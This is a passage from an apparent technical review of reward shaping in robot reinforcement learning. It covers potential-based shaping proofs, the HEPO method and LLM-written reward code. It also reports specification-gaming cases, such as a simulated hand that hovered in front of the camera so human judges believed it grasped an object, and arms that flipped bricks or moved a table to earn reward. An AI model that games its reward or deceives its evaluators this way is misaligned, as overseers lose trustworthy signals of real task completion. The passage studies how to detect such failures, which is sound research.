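They also compared the policy with a robot that kept its grip fixed after picking up the tool and moved only its arm. Both swept with a brush, in five trials for each starting position. When the brush started the right way round, the policy scored 98.0 per cent and the fixed grip 61.0. When it started on its side and needed a quarter turn, the policy scored 82.7 and the fixed grip 10.8, because the arm hit the table as it tried to make the turn by itself. The fixed-grip robot followed a plan worked out beforehand and could not correct small errors, which may explain much of the gap in the easier version. Its large drop in the harder version is better evidence that the hand needs to turn the tool within its grasp. The reward contains no term for turning the tool this way, but the policy learned to do it because many of the target poses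 were hard to reach otherwise.

Kedia and colleagues also trained six specialist policies in simulation, one for each kind of tool, and each practised with one tool on one path. The hammer specialist, for example, learned to swing the mallet downwards. On their own tool and path, the specialists did about as well as the general policy. On a new path with the same tool, they reached only the first few poses, in which the tool leaves the table. With a new tool on the old path, they did even worse, while the general policy still scored highly.

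The specialists learned a narrow routine, although they had the same reward, network design and rules for ending an episode as the learner that acquired a flexible skill. The difference therefore came from the variety of tools and poses in training. The learning algorithm also mattered, since training went much worse when Kedia and colleagues used a more common one.

The hammering task includes a real nail, but none of these scores measures whether the hammer drives it in. A trial scores 100 per cent if the hammer passes through all the poses. The software moves on to the next pose only when the tool has reached the current one, so a hammer lowered slowly onto the nail scores as well as one that strikes it hard.

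The tolerance is also generous for this purpose. A hammer with its handle exactly in place could point 16 degrees to one side, or be twisted up to 56 degrees about the handle, and still count. At 16 degrees, a head 15 centimetres from the middle of the handle would be about 4 centimetres off and miss the nail. The robot may well have been more accurate than that, but the score would not show it. The policy also receives information only about the tool and its next pose, not the nail, so if someone moved the nail after the video, the hammer would go to the old place. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that following the poses "does not guarantee functional task completion", especially where the tool must exert a lot of force.

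*Grasp to Act* (2026) scores the result more directly, by completion rates on real tasks that include hammering, sawing and cutting. Its method combines a planned grasp with reinforcement learning and had the highest rates of the methods compared.

*SimDuoReal* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the SimToolReal reward to two hands, keeping the keypoints and still rewarding only new progress. With two hands, the learner has another way to stop halfway, because it can earn reward by carrying an object as far as one hand reaches and never pass it to the other. Yan and colleagues dealt with this mainly through the training episodes. Some began with an object in one hand and a target that only the other could reach, and the target counted only after the second hand had touched the object and the first had let go.

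Yan and colleagues' policy completed 61 of 80 real trials. Two of the four tasks required a physical result, either a scanner reading a barcode or a peg reaching a set depth in a hole. In the other two, sweeping and stirring, the robot only had to complete the motion twice. They note that target poses still do not directly capture behaviour that depends on force or timing, and driving a nail depends on both.

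## How to add guidance without changing which behaviour is best

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because on each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

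*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the mistake with a row of four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The learner loses 1 point for every ordinary step and gains 100 for the step into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. An ordinary step right now gains 2 points and a step left loses 1, so a learner that moves back and forth between two positions gains 1 point per round trip. With no discount and no time limit, it can eventually collect more this way than by reaching the goal. If the designer also takes away 3 points for each step left, a round trip gains 2 points and loses 4, for a net loss of 2, the same as for two wasted steps in the original task.

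### Rewarding changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor the learner already uses. The potential works rather like height on a hillside, with a reward for climbing and a charge for going down.

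To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T actions, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, and only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer makes the first term zero by giving the final state a potential of 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀).

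The learner's actions can't change the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. A policy that was better than another by 5 points is still better by 5 points. The argument applies to each possible course of events separately, so it also holds when the environment is partly random. Because the differences between policies don't change, their order stays the same and a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

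For the hammer arm, let Φ be 1 when the gripper is near the hammer and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.99. The arm starts away from the hammer, so the total should be zero. Suppose it gets there with its first action. That action earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Each later step of waiting earns 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. An arm that waits for ever collects

0.99 − 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.99 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

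An arm that immediately backs away loses 1 point on its second action, worth 0.99 after discounting, so it also ends up with zero. Under the earlier reward of 1 point per step near the hammer, waiting was worth 100. Now only driving the nail changes the return, but the arm still gets 0.99 when it first reaches the hammer, before it has learned anything about nails.

### Other forms of reward, and the condition on the converse

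Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and no potential can produce it, then there is at least one environment and task reward for which adding the term makes a worse policy the best one. The result assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. In their words, other changes to the reward may mislead the learner "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task). The exception is multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, which never changes the best policy.

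The converse therefore does not show that every other shaping term does harm. A reward of 1 per step near the hammer is not derived from a potential, but a large enough bonus for finishing makes it harmless in a task where success ends the episode. This depends on the task, so the same reward could fail in another one. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about the environment, so knowing a little about the environment does not necessarily make other forms safe.

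### Where the guarantee can fail

The most common way to lose the guarantee is to leave the potential nonzero when an episode ends. Suppose the hammer arm keeps its potential of 1 at the end of an episode, and that a violent collision with the bench also ends the episode. An arm that reaches the hammer and crashes on its 20th action earns a shaping total of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. An arm that drives the nail on its 100th action, still holding the hammer, earns 0.99¹⁰⁰ from shaping and 0.99⁹⁹ for the nail, or about 0.74 in total. If the job takes at least 100 actions, crashing is now the better policy. With a potential of 0 in every final state, crashing earns nothing and driving the nail earns about 0.37.

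*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also sets the final potential to zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. Otherwise, an arm that waits beside the hammer for all 200 actions keeps 0.13 in shaping reward. When a neural network learns the potential, the designer has to set the final value to zero explicitly, because training will not necessarily do so.

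The discount in the shaping term also has to match the learner's. Suppose the designer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, while the learner still discounts by 0.99. Reaching the hammer gives 1 and waiting gives 0, so if there is no time limit, an arm that reaches the hammer at once and waits forever has a return of 1. An arm that goes on to drive the nail also gets 1 for reaching the hammer. Its last action gets 1 for the nail but loses 1 because the potential drops to zero, so its return is also 1, and leaving out γ has removed the advantage of finishing.

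Even when the designer gets all this right, the theorem shows only that shaping does not change which policy is best. It does not guarantee that a learner with limited time will find that policy, or that shaping will help.

### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, explains how the potential affects learning. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, a learner with shaping corrects its estimate by a fraction of

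r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. Now take a second learner that gets no shaping reward but begins with every estimate raised by Φ(s). Its correction is a fraction of

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives the first expression again. If the two learners have the same experiences, they therefore make the same corrections, and the second learner's estimates stay higher by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Learners usually choose by comparing actions, for example by taking the one with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. Two learners that choose this way will behave identically.

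A potential therefore has the same effect as giving the learner a first guess at how good each state is. The guess saves time if it is good, but otherwise the learner has to unlearn it. Wiewiora warned that if a learner's estimates start too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. Course slides from Brown University (2024) likewise note that a terrible potential wastes exploration, even though the best policy stays the same.

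The equivalence is exact for learners that store each estimate separately in a table. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* against assuming it holds for neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others.

The ideal potential would be the highest return obtainable from each state. The best action would then earn zero on average and every other action would earn less, so the learner would need to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns would have little need for training, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of the tasks Klassen describes from the 1999 paper, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step and has to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is minus the estimated number of steps left, which comes from counting the remaining stages and assuming the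 agent is halfway through the current one.

The hammer job has four stages and takes about 100 steps. If the learner lost 1 point per step, the potential would be −87.5 during the reach, −62.5 once the arm arrives at the handle, −37.5 after the grasp and −12.5 with the hammer above the nail. Without discounting, the learner would earn 25 points for completing each of the first three stages.

### Why the size of the potential matters in practice

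Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-final state does not change which policy is best, but it can determine whether a learner succeeds. Müller and Kudenko showed how much a learner's starting estimates matter by testing one on a 25-by-25 grid. They gave it the ideal potential, so the best action always earned 0 and any other action earned less. The learner found the route quickly when all its estimates started at 0, though its performance took longer to settle. It failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

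If a learner's value estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, including the best one, so the learner keeps trying others. Starting the estimates at −1 tends to make it repeat its early mistakes, because almost anything it tries turns out better than estimated.

A neural network's starting estimates are hard to set directly, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential to suit them. In further grid experiments, where the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, only the shift that matched the starting estimates led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When the learner lost 1 point per step, some runs with the matching shift learned very quickly and others never did. With their discount of 0.95 and starting estimates of 0, this shift lowers the potential by 20 in every state except final ones, where it must remain 0. The learner then earns about 20 points wherever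 an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. Some learners kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had stopped.

The size of the potential must also suit the reward for success. When the estimates start at 0 and driving the nail earns 1, Müller and Kudenko's bounds require the potential just before the end to lie between 0 and 1. In the hammer example it is exactly 1, which breaks this rule. The final blow earns 1 for the nail and loses 1 for the drop in potential, so the first success doesn't raise the arm's estimate for that blow. Halving the potential would leave a net reward of 0.5 for the blow without changing the best policy.

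A smoothly varying potential can also penalise small improvements. Suppose Φ is 1 minus the gripper's distance from the handle in metres. At 10 centimetres, a careful movement of 5 millimetres towards the handle earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004. Any approach of less than 9 millimetres from there also earns a negative reward. The sums still balance over the whole episode, but in the first updates a learner may come to avoid the slow, precise movements it needs for a grasp.

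Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using a potential that grows exponentially. They used a base of 32 in their experiments. If the hammer arm used 32 raised to the power of the old potential, any approach of more than about 3 millimetres would earn a reward, wherever the gripper was.

### The dispute over turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to score states. A designer might want to say "close the fingers when they are around the handle" without working out how valuable each position is. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential automatically. While practising the task, the learner also trains a second set of value estimates, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. The successive versions of these estimates serve as a changing potential, which depends on the action as well as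 the state. Once the estimates settle, the shaping reward equals the original advice on average.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice to move right or down. A learner given the advice as a plain extra reward got worse with practice because, as in the bicycle example, it had found a loop that earned reward. A learner given the converted advice reached the goal sooner than one without advice. The researchers concluded that the best policy would be unchanged if the second set of estimates started at zero.

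In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in the proof. Shaping lowers the value of each action by its potential. The original proof used the potential from the start of training, which was zero for every action. At any later time, the value is lower by the current potential, which differs between actions and so can change which one looks best.

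The original claim is also open to doubt for a simpler reason. Adding unsuitable advice directly to the reward can change the best policy, so a method that ends up adding the same amounts on average almost certainly can too.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only good advice, so the error did not show up in their results. Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of four squares and an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. A corrected version, which adds the current potential back before choosing an action, found it. But with good advice, this version learned more slowly than a learner given no advice, because the correction tends to cancel the encouragement the advice gives.

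Behboudian and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The learner estimates the value of the task and the value of the advice separately, and the advice's influence on its choice of action falls to zero during training. In their tests, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the learner recovered when it was bad. The designer still has to decide how fast the influence should fade. They got their best results by fading bad advice sooner than good advice, which a designer can do only if they can tell which kind it is.

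### Bonuses for exploration and potentials that change

Fading the guidance can also fail if the learner still needs it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where a player must do many things correctly before scoring. Learners usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but this bonus can distract them from the score. When Forbes and colleagues faded the bonus with Behboudian's method, the learner did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

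A potential-based correction did worse still and never scored a point. It leaves the learner's bonuses in place until the end of the episode, then subtracts them all at once. Because discounting shrinks later rewards, the final penalty must be much larger than the early bonuses it cancels. With a discount of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling a single point from the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000.

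Forbes and colleagues instead adjust the bonus for each action. The learner estimates the return from the game and the return from the bonus separately. If an action looks worse than the current policy for the game, the method lowers its bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good for the game, the method raises its bonus where necessary so that it doesn't look worse overall. The total bonus can then depend on what the learner does, which standard potentials don't allow.

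This does not contradict the converse, because the method uses estimates of how actions turn out in this environment. The guarantee is weaker in practice, since it depends on those estimates being accurate and on the learner settling on a stable policy. All three versions scored higher than the earlier corrections. The version that phases the adjustment in as the estimates improve also scored higher than the unadjusted bonus, though a margin that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100.

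Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee also holds when potentials change during training. When the learner leaves a state, the designer must subtract the same potential that was added when it arrived. Suppose the potential near the hammer rises from 1 to 2 while the arm is waiting. The arm earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 on that step for doing nothing, but it loses 0.02 on each later step of waiting, and over an endless wait the total is still zero.

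Bahrpeyma describes how common training software can break this pairing. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software updates the potential for the state the arm reached but keeps the old value for the state it left, every stored step of waiting earns 0.98, so the learner is again rewarded for loitering. Recalculating both values with the current potential avoids this error. But the reward then changes slightly after every update, and the theorem does not cover how well the learner handles that.

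### What perfect behaviour cannot reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied the reverse problem of working out the reward from behaviour. No number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that lead to exactly the same behaviour. If the learner behaves perfectly, this includes rewards that differ only by a potential-based term.

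Suppose one hammer arm is trained only on the reward for a driven nail, while another is trained with an added potential for being near the hammer. If both learned the same best policy, an observer would see identical movements. Moving the nail or changing the friction of the bench would not reveal a difference as long as both arms still behaved perfectly, because the theorem holds in every environment. Knowing that a designer rewarded an arm for approaching the hammer also does not show that the arm now values closeness for its own sake.

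Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as does changing the reward for an event that cannot happen in the training environment. If the hammer in the workshop always has a steel head, an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour what the reward for using a foam one would be. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work in which watching the same agent in several tasks reduced this uncertainty.

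Some of the uncertainty about the reward does not matter. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer can accept several candidate rewards if they all lead to the same result, and the best policy drives the nail with or without the potential. But a reward for bringing the hammer down on one particular spot may fit the same perfect training record, and its best policy would keep hitting that spot if the nail were moved.

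## How shaped rewards go wrong and how to notice

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy unchanged, but this helps only if the reward for the task itself is right, and many designers of robot rewards don't use potentials. In either case, the learner may earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples (*Specification gaming*, 2020). The best-known ones with robot arms and hands date from 2017 and 2018, but designers still make similar mistakes.

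### Measuring the wrong part of a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. In the final version, the arm earned the grasping part of its reward when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that a brick at that height must be in the gripper.

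While Popov and colleagues were still designing the reward, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. They explain that they had calculated the grasping reward "with the wrong reference point on the brick". According to Krakovna and colleagues, this point was on the bottom face, which is at height zero when the brick stands upright on the table. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the height of the brick, even though the arm hasn't lifted the brick. A point at the centre of the brick would have stayed at about the same height.

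Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as one for stacking, whereas the original paper places the mistake in the grasping term. The repair depends on which term is at fault. A faulty grasping term needs a better test of grasping, such as whether the fingers touch the brick. If the stacking test were at fault, the designer would have to add conditions to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the brick to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

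*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, includes a simulated pancake-making robot from 2018. Its reward depended on how long the pancake stayed off the ground, so it threw the pancake as high as it could.

A single sign error can make a shaped reward fail. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) had twelve graduate students write rewards for training a simulated arm to open a cabinet. Two of the rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned more by moving away from the cabinet. All four training methods in the comparison scored zero with both rewards.

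### A hand between the camera and the object

When success is hard to measure, a person can judge it instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They used the answers to train a neural network that estimates a reward for each step. If the estimates add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the network's predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

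exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

For example, a lead of 2 points gives an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the estimates until these predictions fit the answers, while the robot learns to maximize the estimated reward.

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to hover in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp in the video.

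The hand could learn to appear to grasp the object without any intention to deceive. In a flat picture, fingers in front of an object look much like fingers around it, so the judges preferred such clips and the estimated reward for those positions rose. Random movement is also much more likely to put the hand in front of the object than to produce a firm grasp.

Christiano and colleagues' method allows for some human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. But a misleading camera angle pushes most viewers towards the same wrong answer, so more comparisons from that camera would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

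A judge watching the hammer arm from directly above would have the same difficulty, because a hammer held over the nail would look like one resting on it. Software that judges success from images can make similar errors.

### Moving the table instead of the block

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a set of simulated robot tasks, including one in which an arm with its fingers locked together has to push a block to a target on a table. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a case in which an arm got the block to the target by moving the table. It cites a 2018 report by Chopra on the GitHub page of OpenAI Gym, the software collection that included the task. The one-sentence entry doesn't include how the arm moved the table or how often.

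The account is plausible because the target is fixed in the room, not on the table. The Farama Foundation's documentation defines the target as a point with three coordinates, and the arm succeeds when the block is within 5 centimetres of it. If the table slides 10 centimetres to the left and carries the block with it, the block gets 10 centimetres closer to a target on that side. The designer could prevent this by fixing the table in place or by measuring the block's position relative to the table.

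Shaping probably did not cause this. According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, these tasks use a sparse reward by default, which is −1 at every step until the object reaches the target and 0 once it is there. A sparse reward can therefore be wrong too. Adding a potential-based term would not have helped, because moving the table would have remained just as good a solution. Similarly, if the hammer arm's success check measured the height of the nail's head above the floor, the arm could pass by knocking the board off the bench.

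Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm may find an intricate solution of this kind that a weaker one would miss, so specifying the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve.

### Holding the brick and never stacking it

Popov and colleagues also describe an arm that picked up the brick but would not stack it. The grasping reward ended before the stacking reward began, so the arm had to pass through a stretch with no reward.

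The values in their final reward show how this can happen. Holding the brick up earns 0.25 per step, and a finished stack earns 1 per step until the episode ends. Suppose 100 steps remain and lowering the brick takes 10 steps without reward. An arm that keeps holding the brick earns 25, while one that stacks it earns 90. But if a failed attempt earns nothing, an arm that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts averages 90p, which exceeds 25 only when p is above about 28 per cent. Early in training, an arm that succeeds once in 50 attempts averages 1.8, so it may stop trying to stack long before it becomes good enough for stacking to earn more than holding.

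The hammer arm that waited beside its tool was following the best policy under a badly chosen reward. In the brick task, stacking is the best policy, but the learner doesn't reach it. Popov and colleagues solved this with a reward that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the gripped brick approaches its place on the other brick.

Designers still have to guard against this kind of failure, as Yan and colleagues did in 2026 with their two-handed robot.

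### How trial and error fits a reward to one algorithm

Most designers write a reward, train a policy with it, and change the reward based on the result. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) found that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the learner did well enough.

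The designer keeps whichever reward works best, often after testing with only one learning algorithm and one group of settings. The reward may work partly because its size happens to suit that algorithm's initial estimates or learning rate. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting.

The test used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A designer can use the score as the reward, or add shaping, for example by rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst.

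Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, then repeated the training with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With one reward, the agent avoided hunger for an average of about 6 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, gave a correlation of 0.11.

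The researchers also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation between the two rankings of the rewards was between −0.08 and 0.13. For the sixth pair it was 0.25, and the best reward for both algorithms was the plain score, with no shaping.

The most extreme differences are partly due to luck. One reward at first scored about 2,000 times higher with one algorithm than with another. When Booth and colleagues ran the comparison another 30 times, the ratio was roughly 9, which is still a large difference for the same reward on the same task.

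They then gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the task, choosing their own reward, algorithm and settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain score, yet 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout, 15 had overfitted, which the researchers defined as discarding a reward that did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, equivalent to 4 more steps without hunger in an episode of 200, but some differences were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 over all of training with one algorithm, and submitted one that scored 1,031.

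Fifty-three per cent of the participants also submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. Most had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and given each a number to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the food was near the water, but when they were in opposite corners the best policy was to stay by the water and never eat. On the smaller grid, the walk to the food takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. The agent's chance of arriving without becoming thirsty again is about 73 per cent on the short walk and 39 per cent on the long one.

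All these results come from one simple task whose reward has only four numbers to tune. A robot reward with ten terms has many more, so overfitting could be worse there, but Booth and colleagues didn't test one. They recommend defining two rewards, one that specifies the real task and one for training, which the designer can tune along with the algorithm's other settings.

### Checking a reward

The designer can make the first check without any training, by writing down a few possible episodes and adding up the reward for each. For the hammer arm, these might be doing nothing, waiting beside the hammer, bending the nail and driving the nail properly. If waiting earns more than driving the nail, the reward is wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, but warns that the result may be unreliable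 if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. Knox and colleagues offer eight simple checks for flaws in a reward.

During training, the designer should plot every reward term separately, because the total can hide changes in individual terms. If the hammer arm's rewards for approach and grip rise and then level off while the reward for the nail stays at zero, the arm is stuck at an early stage. If the movement penalty shrinks to almost zero and no other term rises, the arm has probably learned to keep still. Plotting the physical measurements also helps. With the two faulty cabinet rewards, the distance term would have risen along with the distance to the cabinet, which would have revealed the wrong sign.

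The designer also needs a measure of success that isn't used in training. The clearest sign of reward hacking is a return that keeps rising while this measure stays flat or falls. The measure should rely on different information from the reward, or it may contain the same mistake. For the pushing task, the designer could pair a reward based on the block's position in the room with a success measure based on its position on the table.

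Next, the designer should sort the episodes by return and watch those at the top. Any loophole the learner has found is likely to show up there, as the flipped brick would have. Random episodes are less useful for this, especially early on, when the learner may have found the loophole only a few times. The designer should also watch from an angle that the judges or the software did not use, since a view from the side would have shown the gap between the robot hand and the object.

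To find out what each term contributes, the designer can remove one at a time and train again. If the success rate stays the same, the term is unnecessary. If it improves, the term was drawing the learner away from the task. Popov and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding terms while training an arm to stack one brick on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack. Adding a reward for grasping taught it to grasp, but slowly. Adding another for reaching the brick made this much faster, but the arm still got no further than grasping. It solved the whole task only after they added a reward for carrying the brick towards the other brick.

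A comparison like this needs several runs for each version, because two learners with the same reward can get different results by chance. Popov and colleagues trained ten learners for each condition. Repeating the comparison with a second algorithm, or at least a different discount, shows whether a reward term helps in general or only with the original settings.

Finally, the designer should test the policy from different starting positions. Popov and colleagues tested their finished policy from 1,000 random starts, and it stacked the brick in 95.5 per cent of them. If success drops sharply in some arrangements, the policy may have had too little practice there, or the reward may be wrong for them. Training a new learner in the difficult arrangement helps to show which. If it succeeds, the first policy probably just lacked practice. If it earns a high return but still fails at the task,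 the reward is wrong. Booth and colleagues checked the rewards more directly, by calculating the best policy for each layout. They found that 83 per cent of the participants' rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent were valid when they were in opposite corners.

### HEPO: using shaping terms only as far as they help

Even a reward with no outright mistakes needs a careful balance between the shaping terms and the task reward. Lee and colleagues developed Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO) to adjust this balance during training.

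HEPO trains two policies side by side. The first, the *heuristic policy*, learns from the shaping terms alone. The second learns from the shaping terms and the task reward together, under the condition that it must do at least as well on the task as the first. If J is a policy's average return from the task reward and H its average return from the shaping terms, the second policy maximises

(1 + α)J + H,

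where α is an extra weight that is never negative. After each round of training, the software updates it by the rule

new α = α − η × (J of the second policy − J of the heuristic policy),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the heuristic policy drives the nail in 30 per cent of episodes and the second policy in 20 per cent, with a reward of 1 for each nail and no discount. With η at 1, α rises by 0.1, so the nail counts for more in the next round. If the second policy moves ahead, α falls again and the shaping terms regain some of their influence. Each policy carries out half of the practice episodes, and both learn from all of them.

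Lee and colleagues compared HEPO with other methods on 29 simulated tasks, 20 of which involved two-handed manipulation. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the benchmark's own shaping terms scores about 1. HEPO averaged 1.13 over the middle half of the runs. A fixed mixture of task reward and shaping terms averaged 0.84, and the task reward alone averaged 0.17.

Potential-based shaping averaged only 0.02. The theorem behind it doesn't promise fast learning, though Lee and colleagues take the low score as evidence that its guarantee rarely holds in practice. They also used the benchmark's existing shaping rewards as the potential, though its designers had not written them for that purpose. The result is a good reason not to convert a ready-made reward this way, but it is weaker evidence against a potential designed for the task.

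The twelve graduate students who wrote rewards for the cabinet task had varying experience in robotics and machine learning. They had only a short time to train policies, watch videos of them and revise their rewards. Lee and colleagues then trained new policies on each finished reward, both with HEPO and with an ordinary algorithm that used only the student's reward. HEPO did better on nine of the twelve rewards. On a scale where 1 is the score achieved with the benchmark's carefully engineered reward, HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of the runs, and the ordinary algorithm averaged 0.44.

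HEPO made the most difference when a student's reward was reasonable but badly weighted. One student had set the penalty for movement at 1 instead of the benchmark's 7.5, and HEPO raised the score from 0.30 to 1.68. Five of the other rewards already scored about 1.5 or more with the ordinary algorithm, and HEPO raised those scores to just over 2. On one of its nine wins, however, HEPO scored only 0.07, which is far from solving the task.

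HEPO did not correct for the two rewards with the wrong sign. Its update rule helps explain why. If neither policy ever opens the cabinet, both have a J of zero, so the difference between them is zero and α does not change. The second policy then has only the misleading shaping terms to learn from. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and that training two policies takes more memory.

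HEPO also depends on J measuring the right thing. In the pushing task, J would count a block that reached the target by moving with the table as a success, and the condition would require the second policy to score at least as well on that measure. If a nail bent flat could pass the hammer arm's success check, HEPO would increase the weight on flattening nails whenever the heuristic policy flattened more of them than the second policy did.

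## Rewards written by language models or learned from video

Writing a shaped reward by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so researchers have tried to automate it in two ways. A language model can write the reward as code, as in the block-moving tests by Turcato and colleagues, or a neural network can estimate from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed.

### Language models that write reward code

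The basic loop comes from Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. The designer gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's code, which lists the quantities a reward can use. The model writes several candidate rewards, and the software trains a policy on each. The software then picks the candidate whose policy does best on a separate measure of success and returns it to the model with statistics on each reward term, which the model uses to write an improved batch. In several simulated tasks, GPT-4's rewards led to better policies than rewards written by people. Text2Reward, from the same year, also has a language model turn a description of the goal into code for a dense reward, and people can suggest corrections after watching the trained robot.

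*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied Eureka's loop to a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors. The hand had to hold an object clear of its palm and keep turning it about each of three axes, with the palm facing up or down. The simulator has more than 70 variables, compared with about 10 in Eureka's own examples. With Eureka's original prompt, none of the rewards written by five language models from 2024 and early 2025 produced even a fifth of a turn per episode.

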